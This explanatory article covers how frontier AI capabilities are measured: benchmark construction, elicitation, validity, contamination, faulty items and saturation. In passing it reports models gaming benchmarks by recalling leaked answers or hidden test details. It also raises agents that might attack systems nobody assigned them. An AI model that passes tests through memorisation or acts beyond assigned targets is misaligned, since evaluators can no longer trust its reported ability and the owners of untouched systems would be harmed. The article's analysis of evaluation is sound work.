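# How the capabilities of frontier AI models are measured, and whether new methods are needed

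## What a capability evaluation is

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do. An evaluator gives the system tasks, such as answering exam questions, fixing bugs in a computer program or buying something on a website, then grades the results and draws a conclusion about the system's ability. Most evaluations today test large language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare models.

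Developers test models before release, government institutes test them for dangers, and customers read the results before they buy. Several of the best-known benchmarks no longer distinguish between the strongest models, because those models all score near the top. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists several prominent tests that had successors within two years, and describes those successors as close to their own limits. Evaluations can go wrong in many ways, and whether the solution is a better benchmark or a different kind of test depends on what went wrong.

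### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable available at the time. A model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is a model that acts over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. For example, it runs a command, reads the result, and chooses the next command based on that result.

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the prompts (the text the model receives), tools and memory, and it handles errors. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two kinds of harness. The evaluation harness runs the tasks, records every step and grades the results. The agent harness, which other writers call a scaffold, lets a model act as an agent. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and its harness together.

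Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, a larger budget or further training. An evaluator who does too little of it will blame the model for failures caused by a poor prompt. But one who rewrites the prompt twenty times against the same questions ends up with a prompt tailored to those questions. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), therefore recommends splitting the tasks. As a rule of thumb, evaluators use 70–80% to tune the set-up and leave the other 20–30% untouched until the final run.

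Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot measure traits such as personality directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise treats a model's capability as a theoretical quantity that evaluators can only infer from indicators. If several tests all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity) and correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If every test correlates equally with every other, the "mathematics" score may be little more than a general score.

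### Best case, average and tendency

Someone who asks whether a model can do a task may want to know whether it ever succeeds under good conditions, how often it succeeds in ordinary use, or whether it would do it unprompted. These questions need different tests, but people often confuse them.

The gap between best and average performance is partly arithmetic. Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, written pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. The chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, written pass^k, is $p^k$. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has about a 42% chance of succeeding on all of three attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 98%. The same agent can therefore look nearly perfect or unreliable, depending on which figure the evaluator reports.

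An average over many tasks loses even more information. One model might solve each task 75% of the time, while another always solves half the tasks and solves each of the rest 50% of the time. Both average 75%, but if each task is attempted three times, the first model would be expected to succeed every time on about 42% of tasks and the second on about 56%. Distinguishing the two models requires repeated trials on each task.

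Most published scores come from one model and one sampled answer per question. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) compared such scores, across 21 models and 16 benchmarks, with what the same budget could achieve using several models and repeated answers. Choosing among models for each question cut errors by 54% on average, and choosing among repeated answers as well cut them by 82%. Both figures were calculated after the fact. A practical rule for sending each question to the right model is still future work, so the 82% is closer to an upper limit than to what a user would get today.

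Early warning depends on knowing the most a model can do, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks measure this badly. An agent may fail because it hits a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block bots) or because a server goes down. A person can step in to clear such obstacles on a single task, but not across hundreds. They concede that one success under favourable conditions gives little idea of what to expect from a typical attempt, and they recommend reporting success rates at different budgets alongside the best case.

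Success without cheating shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, different tools or a different budget. The best result measured without cheating is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

A model's propensity is what it tends to do. Tests of propensity and tests of capability can easily confuse the two, since a model that declines to answer a chemistry question can score the same zero as a model that does not know the answer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that existing propensity tests often mix up tendency with ability, or with the model's rules for refusing, when the situations vary in difficulty. More ability never hurts on a task, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong. For example, an agent that handles payments might send money to the wrong account if it is not cautious enough, or ask for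 confirmation until the customer gives up if it is too cautious. The paper therefore models the chance of success as highest when the tendency falls within the range the task requires, and lower on either side.

### From one question to a claim

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is among the simplest benchmarks, which makes it a good example to follow from start to finish. Most of the details below come from *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the model developers.

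The task is a question with four possible answers. Somebody chose its subject, difficulty and format. Random guessing gives an average score of 25%, and a model can sometimes rule out wrong options without being able to produce the right answer unaided.

The evaluator puts the question in a **prompt** that also contains instructions. Epoch AI compared four widely used software libraries and found four different wordings. One ends with a suggestion to think step by step, and another requires a fixed format for the last line. The default temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an openly downloadable OpenAI model, average scores ran from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI found these differences statistically insignificant. With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about three percentage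 points.

**The harness and the connection to the model.** For a single question, the harness does little more than send the prompt and wait, but the result can depend on where it sends the prompt. Several companies may host the same open model, and some of them cut answers short. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens (word fragments) to work through GPQA Diamond properly, and some hosts allow fewer. In one case, the instruction about how hard to reason never reached the model, so three different effort settings produced the same performance. With agents, the harness itself matters much more. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, switching only the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

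A model's answer to the same question varies from run to run, even at temperature zero, because of how hosts batch requests. An evaluator who runs the question set once sees only one of the answers the model might give to each question. Epoch AI says evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times.

**The grader.** A pattern-matching rule looks for the letter of the chosen option. A correct answer in a form the rule does not recognise gets no credit. Numerical answers are harder to grade. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the computed results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results involved chance and could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model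 scored 95%. Anthropic changed the grading and the scaffold together, so it is unknown how much of the 53-point gain came from each.

**The score** is a single number that summarises the 198 marks, or more if the model attempted each question several times. It could be the mean, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, or the share where the majority answer was correct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises matching the statistic to the purpose, using the mean for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk.

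The claim "this model answers 77% of these questions correctly under these settings" is close to a plain report of fact. "This model has graduate-level knowledge of science" is a much broader claim, and "this model could assist a working chemist" is broader still. A more precise score does not justify moving from the first claim to the third. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, separates the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from its task and its metric. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems with short answers, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. A critic can accept the answer key and the scoring and still doubt that grade-school word problems measure mathematical reasoning.

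A claim about capability should also state the test settings. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a statement about capability that leaves out the elicitation is really a statement about a testing configuration. Epoch AI publishes its configuration, including its empty system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's question), and the task definitions for several benchmarks. Publishing these details is not yet the norm. NIST, the US standards institute, took comments on draft guidance until March 2026. Its call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices in this area as only beginning to emerge.

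### Five levels of evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues arrange evaluation methods on a gradient with five levels, from cheap and uniform to expensive and lifelike.

The simplest evaluations consist of single questions, as in GPQA or MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. An evaluator can put thousands of them to every model on the market and grade the answers at almost no cost. But the format is unrealistic because, as Kapoor and colleagues remark in the web version of their paper, people rarely talk to a model in multiple-choice questions.

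The next type of evaluation tests open-ended chat. WildBench, for example, uses difficult requests from real users. These tests capture more of what makes an answer useful, but they have no answer key, so the score depends on the judgement of a grader, often another language model. The exchanges are also still short.

The third level is the agent benchmark scored by outcome. In SWE-bench, an agent receives a bug report from a public software project and has to change the code to fix it. Automated tests then check whether the fix works. This is much closer to a programmer's job, and the grading is again objective, but the score doesn't show how the agent arrived at the fix. Project maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass.

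Agent benchmarks with log analysis restore some of that. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. Its staff also check the record of each run for errors and cheating. Checking these records is laborious, and the tasks are still specified in advance and confined to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

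Open-world evaluations are at the top. They are long, messy tasks in or close to a real setting, which researchers run a few times and judge mainly by reading the record. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review, and it succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. A benchmark's fixed tasks would have left out most of what made this hard, such as certificates, forms and a privacy policy. But two groups that attempt the same task may not get comparable results, and with so few runs, luck can outweigh the difference between two agents. It is also harder to tell how much human help contributed to a success.

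The boundaries between levels are loose. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of professional work tasks, for human experts to grade, which puts it near the top of the gradient. But most people see results from a version that a language model grades, which sits at the third level. The scheme comes from advocates of the top level, though they present open-world evaluation as a complement to benchmarks and count its lack of standardisation as a real loss.

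### Which decisions need which evidence

Imagine an agent that, given a piece of commercial software, finds a working way to break into it on one attempt in twenty.

A company thinking of buying the agent to check its own code would want to know how often an ordinary run succeeds on similar code, how many false alarms it produces, and how much it costs. If the success rate were 5%, the company might well decline to buy it. NIST (2026) lists business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports, and average performance matters most in procurement.

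The developer deciding whether to release the agent has to consider an attacker who can try fifty times and will know at once when an attempt has worked. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one break-in is 92%. The developer also needs to know whether a better harness would raise the 5%, which means testing with strong elicitation and the model's safeguards switched off. To decide whether the safeguards are good enough, it has to rerun the tasks with them switched on while people try to get round them. If the agent is to work unsupervised, the developer also needs to test whether it attacks systems that nobody asked it to touch, because success rates on assigned targets don't measure that.

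A regulator needs results that others can confirm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity (that results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Forecasters can tolerate a test that is somewhat too easy or too hard, as long as it stays the same from one model to the next. If the evaluator improves the harness between two models, the forecaster can no longer tell how much of the rise in scores came from the models. The developer worried about attackers, however, would want the better harness at once.

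## Question sets and professional exams

Anyone who builds a set of test questions has to decide who writes them, who checks the answers, what form the answers take and which questions to throw out. These choices affect what a score on the set means.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, introduced a test usually called MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to nutrition. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice papers for professional exams. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and most models of the time scored about that. The best, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is $k + (1-k)/4$, so 43.9% corresponds to knowing about a quarter of the answers. Hendrycks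 and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. By mid-2024 several models scored about 88%, and the best have since passed 90%.

Reusing existing questions saves effort, but it also carries over their mistakes, and the answers may already be in a model's training data. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% of the full set contain errors. Virology was the worst subject they reported, with errors in 57% of its questions and a wrong official answer for a third of them.

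Later benchmark builders commissioned new questions and filtered them for difficulty by testing them on either people or models. GPQA tested its questions on people, and its Diamond set contains those that two experts answered correctly and most of the skilled non-experts got wrong, even with web access.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. Its questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. The public set has 2,500 questions, of which 41% are mathematics. About three-quarters require a short exact answer, and the rest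 are multiple choice, with at least five options. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of the Psalms are closed, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation.

Automatic grading limits what such a test can contain. The organisers told reviewers to reject questions that require a proof or an explanation, because software cannot easily mark such answers against a key.

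Each question went to several leading models before reviewers saw it. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might have been luck. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions and suggested improvements, and a second round of review picked the best. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium reported in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that 6,000 candidates had reached the second round. The organisers also kept a private test set to check whether developers were tuning models to the public questions.

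### The effect of keeping what models fail

The organisers acknowledge that the low scores at launch came partly from the filter. They had used four models to select the questions, and these scored 2.7% (GPT-4o), 4.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 4.6% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 8.0% (o1). Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and left the rest blank could expect to score up to 4.8% overall. GPT-4o scored below that because the set consists largely of questions it had already got wrong, and above zero because models answer differently from run to run.

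The filter also makes comparisons between models less fair. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used to select the questions, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, against 7.8% for o1. Some of that lead may reflect greater ability, but the exam consists of questions that o1 had already answered incorrectly. Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero.

Filtering out questions that models can already solve also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers correctly won't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

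Human reviewers then have to find the faulty questions, but Phan and colleagues did not expect HLE's reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers paid the public to report errors, hired students to work through a sample in full, and removed questions that models could answer with a simple web search. In a final audit of 300 questions, experts still disagreed with the official answer on an estimated 15.4%.

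FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) were likely wrong. The organisers' own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset found about 18% disagreement. Much of the gap comes from differences in procedure. The organisers used several reviewers and let the question's author reply, and their figure rose to 25% when they counted every question that at least one reviewer disputed. Some HLE questions draw on a contributor's own unpublished experiments, which makes it hard for anyone else to judge who is right. Whichever estimate is closer, a model that answers honestly probably can't get a perfect score.

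Models taking HLE also state how confident they are in each answer. The calibration error is the root mean square gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. At launch it ranged from 73% to 89%, which Phan and colleagues read as a sign that models make things up instead of admitting uncertainty. That may be true, but the filter exaggerates the error, because even a well-calibrated model would look overconfident on questions selected because models got them wrong.

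### Scores since launch

Newer models' scores are a better measure of progress, because nobody used those models to select the questions. In the organisers' 2026 paper in *Nature*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%, and GPT-5's calibration error had fallen to 50%. In late November 2026 the top entry on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard scored 54.8%, plus or minus about two points. The next five entries, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 46.1%, scored between 44.3% and 46.5%, too close together to rank.

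The best score has gone from under 10% to over 50% in less than two years. Some of the increase could come from training on the public questions, which developers have had since January 2025. The private set is meant to detect this, but Scale Labs does not report scores on it.

The exam now has several versions. The organisers maintain HLE-Rolling, which they correct as people report errors. In its September 2026 release, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out pool. The same month they launched HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2%. This score isn't comparable with the 54.8% because the questions differ.

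In 2025 the organisers presented the exam as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind, but the *Nature* version calls it an expert-level benchmark and drops the word "final". Both versions say that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

### Exams written for people

Exams written for people come with professionally tested questions and thousands of human results for comparison. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, around the top 10% of test takers. The exam is a licensing test for American lawyers and combines multiple-choice questions with essays and practical writing tasks. The claim spread widely, and *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a Forbes article about it as an example of journalists spreading benchmark scores.

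In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez re-examined the model's percentile by comparing the same score, 298, with a different group of test takers. The top-10% figure matched results from February sittings in Illinois, and many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July.

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays |
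|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | – |
| July candidates, Illinois | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the grading of the essays. Even if the grading was sound, GPT-4 did about as well overall as a typical newly qualified lawyer, and much worse than one on the essays, which are closer to lawyers' everyday work. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are only of historical interest. But the mistake is easy to repeat with any model, because a percentile depends on who else took the exam.

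The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, avoids two weaknesses of question sets. Its six problems are new each year, and graders read a complete proof instead of checking a final answer. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, from solving five of the six problems. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisers could confirm that proofs were correct but could not validate how they were produced, including how much computing power the companies used or whether people had helped.

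### Does a model's exam score mean what a person's does?

A bar exam doesn't test whether a candidate can calm a frightened client, notice that a document is missing from a file or keep track of a case for a year. It can still be a reasonable licensing test if people who do well on it also tend to be better at those tasks, because the score is then indirect evidence of skills the exam leaves out.

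Let $T$ be the exam score and $U$ an untested skill. The best straight-line estimate of $U$ is

$$\hat{U} = \mu_U + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_U}{\sigma_T}\,(T - \mu_T)$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\sigma$ a spread and $\rho$ the correlation between the two. Apart from $T$, everything on the right describes a population, in this case law graduates. If someone puts a model's score into a formula fitted to law graduates, the answer has no support until somebody has measured the untested skill in models too.

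There are good reasons to expect exam scores to relate differently to professional skill in models than in graduates. Graduates have limited time and memory and learn the rules by working through cases, so those who know many rules have usually picked up other skills on the way. A model can learn the rules from far more text than any graduate could read, including old exams and their sample answers, so it may know them without having those other skills. Exam designers also leave out whatever every human candidate can do. For example, they have no reason to test whether law graduates remember in the afternoon what a client told them that morning, but this may be worth testing in a model.

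Exam scores are still some evidence of a model's other abilities, because scores on different benchmarks are correlated. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three broad factors explained much of the variation in scores. A model that beats another on one question set will therefore probably beat it on many others.

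However, the correlation may come from mixing small old models with large new ones, in which case it would be of little help in choosing between this year's best models. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages, because older children are taller and know more words, but within a single school year height is a poor guide to vocabulary. The correlation also only helps to rank models, while a law firm needs to know whether a model is good enough for its work. And most of the scores in such studies come from short tasks with fixed answers, so they can't show whether the pattern extends to a year-long legal case.

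### Explaining discoveries and predicting them

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether skill at scientific reasoning carries over to forecasting. They collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and turned them into four kinds of question. A model had to predict whether an advance would happen by a given date, choose which of four approaches would achieve it, propose its own approach, or predict when the advance would appear.

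GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79.2% of the time on events after its training data ended. It scored 49.1%, no better than chance, on whether an advance would happen at all, and the other five models scored between 45% and 53%. The dates it predicted were 9.5 months too late on average. When it had to propose its own approach, graders found the proposals fairly feasible but rated their resemblance to what the scientists had done 3.3 out of 10.

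These results are good evidence that success on one kind of question about a discovery does not guarantee success on another. Llama 3.3 came last of the six models at picking approaches and first at predicting dates, although the models were tested on different sets of events because their training data ended at different times.

These results are weaker evidence about forecasting itself. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on yes-or-no questions about advances from before its training data ended. A model that can't tell which results have already appeared has some other problem besides poor foresight, such as not knowing the papers. The questions are also unusual as forecasts, because Wu and colleagues started from published findings and mixed in altered versions, so that about 43% of the correct answers were yes. The share would surely be much lower among equally narrow claims that someone simply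 thought up. In one question, they asked whether a study would show by December 2025 that a particular type of opioid compound strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, because so narrow a finding was unlikely to appear by then. That reasoning was sensible, even though the finding did appear.

### How often benchmark builders check validity

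Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks found that builders seldom do this kind of checking. A team of 29 expert reviewers read benchmark papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and recorded how each paper defined the ability, chose and scored the tasks, and supported its claims. According to Branford and Kraft's summary, more than half of the benchmarks relied on a contested definition or gave none, and slightly under half reported no argument or evidence for construct validity. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. A contested definition matters because two benchmarks for "reasoning" may measure different things, so if a model improves on only one of them, nobody can tell whether its reasoning improved.

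The review does not support Branford and Kraft's conclusion that many benchmarks are "largely useless". A benchmark may measure the right thing even if its authors never argued that it does. But the roughly half that passed may include some weak cases, because the review counted a written rationale as support just as it did an experiment. Branford and Kraft are also unfair to HLE. They criticise its organisers for writing that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but their quotation omits the organisers' caveat that high accuracy alone would not suggest an ability to do research.

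Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmark builders. Builders should define the ability they want to measure, measure only that, and choose tasks that represent it. They should also acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, study the errors that models make, and justify their claims about what the test measures.

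HLE meets several of these criteria. It used new questions, held some back and reported margins of error. It is harder to call its tasks representative, because a question was included only if the models of 2024 failed it. The set therefore reflects what those models got wrong at least as much as what experts know. Filtering questions by how people do on them, as GPQA did, avoids that problem but doesn't ensure that the questions will be hard for the next model.

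## How benchmarks lose their value

Even a well-built benchmark can stop providing much information about new models. Its answers may leak into training data, some of its items may turn out to be faulty, or the best models may all score near the top. These problems can look alike from outside, but they need different fixes. Hiding the answers doesn't correct a wrong answer key, for example, and models that already solve every item can't be told apart even with a corrected key.

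### Leaked answers

Contamination is the presence of test items, answers or close paraphrases in a model's training data. The most obvious route is direct copying. Developers train models on huge collections of web pages and public code, which may include benchmarks posted online. A developer can delete a benchmark's own files and still miss copies in forum threads, blog posts and other people's code.

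Test questions also enter training data as paraphrases. Someone translates a question, changes its names and numbers, or asks a model that has seen the test to write practice questions. A model that has learned the solution to the paraphrase needs little further reasoning to solve the original.

Training on tasks nearly identical to a benchmark's is harder to classify. A developer might commission thousands of bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench's format without using any items from it. The model does get better at such tasks, so "contamination" doesn't quite fit. But its score becomes weaker evidence about software engineering in general, because the gain may not extend to other formats. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, remarks that the methods for raising scores are much clearer than those for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

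Developers can check whether test questions leaked into their training data by searching it for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This search finds copies but misses paraphrases and translations. It can also wrongly flag a question that quotes a famous speech, because the speech is all over the web even if the question's answer isn't. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't run the search.

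Benchmark builders can put a canary string, a unique code, in every file. Developers can then filter documents containing the code out of their training data, and outsiders can check whether a model can recite it. Both methods fail if someone pastes a question into a forum without the code.

Another method is to question the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a large test of this kind. SWE-bench takes its tasks from fixes already made to 12 open-source Python projects, so the solutions were public before the benchmark existed. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 knew the official fix and could change tactics depending on the replies. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail the models revealed, and another checked the strongest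 cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given them the answer.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from the code that one fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of a task's problem description and fix when given only the task's ID.

This method misses a model that learned from an answer but can't recite it, or one that its developer has trained not to recite. It also doesn't measure how much a leak raised the score, though one OpenAI finding gives a rough indication. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. Those 31 tasks, out of 500, account for about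 six points of the score. The leak's actual effect could be smaller, because some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses, or larger, because memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks.

To measure how much leaked test items raise scores, an evaluator can write new items by the same method as the old ones and compare the results. Suppose a model scores 90% on the old items and 78% on the new ones. The new items might just be harder, so the evaluator also tests a model that finished training before the old items appeared. If that model's score drops by 4 points, about 8 points of the first model's 12-point drop are probably due to leaks. But training on near-identical tasks raises scores on old and new items equally, so this comparison can't detect its effect.

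### Faulty items

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove bad tasks from the original SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, three per task, and OpenAI kept 500. By February 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

Its staff picked out 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests failed any solution that lacked a function called "get_annotation", a name the description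 never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description had left out. One description covered a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that fixed three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best score of 80.9% would already be close to it.

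Models do pass some faulty tasks, though, and this can distort rankings. Let $f$ be the share of faulty tasks, $a$ a model's success rate on sound tasks and $g$ its success rate on faulty ones. Its score is

$$(1-f)\,a + f\,g$$

With $f$ at 16.4%, a model that solves 95% of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones scores 79.4%. A weaker model that solves only 90% of the sound tasks, but passes 40% of the faulty ones because it has memorized what the tests require, scores higher, at 81.8%.

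Tests that are too lenient inflate scores by passing wrong solutions. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find many of them, since models rarely fail such tests.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which it conceded was not perfect. When OpenAI questioned models about Pro's tasks as it had about Verified's, it found fewer and milder leaks, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. This check covered only contamination, so it does not show how many of Pro's tests would reject a correct solution.

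Mathematics benchmarks have similar problems. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In July 2025, when Tier 4 had 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected edition with 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the new edition, which corresponds to 42 of the 43 problems. The model also solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

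The two scores come from different sets of problems, but the change of set explains little of the rise. Suppose, pessimistically, that 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answer keys, so correct solutions to them were marked wrong. A model that scored 5% overall would then have solved about 9% of the problems with correct keys, still far below 97.6%. The errors would affect strong models' scores much more. A model that could solve every problem would have scored only 58% on the old set, and people might have concluded that AI progress in mathematics had stalled.

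### Ceilings

Even a benchmark with no leaks or faults stops separating models once they all do well on it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently of their developers, removed GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 for this reason. If the benchmark is valid, uniformly high scores mean that the models have mastered the task, but people can no longer use it to tell which model is best.

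*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. If the models are indistinguishable but still far from that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better kind of model might spread the scores out again.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the uncertainty of that gap. Let $s_1$ and $s_5$ be the two scores, written as fractions, and $n$ the number of test items. Then

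$$\mathrm{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$\mathrm{SE}_\Delta$ is roughly the gap that chance alone could produce, and $R$ is the observed gap divided by $\mathrm{SE}_\Delta$. $S$ is the index, which equals 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

On a 400-item benchmark where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, $\mathrm{SE}_\Delta$ is 0.095, $R$ is 0.42, and the index is 0.84, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. If the fifth-best model scored 72% instead, $R$ would be 1.7 and the index 0.05, which is low.

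This formula unusually takes the square root of $n$, where the usual standard error uses $n$ itself. Akhtar and colleagues do this so that a few benchmarks with very large test sets don't dominate the results. Using the full 400 items would lower the index for the gap between 92% and 88% from 0.84 to 0.03. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full $n$ on their own data, the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, out of five.

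The researchers applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. Twenty-nine scored 0.7 or above, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or above. The ranking is more trustworthy than the headline finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated, because that share depends on the square root in the index's formula. The formula also has no term for how close scores are to the maximum. If five models all scored about 20%, the index would be high even though the task was far from solved, so some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated without being solved.

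Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, but partly because a larger $n$ in the formula lowers the index for any given gap. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than those with multiple-choice questions.

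Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as ARC-AGI, remained useful after years of exposure. This gives some support for building benchmarks carefully rather than giving up on them, but it isn't conclusive, because the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average. Akhtar and colleagues say only that expert design may help.

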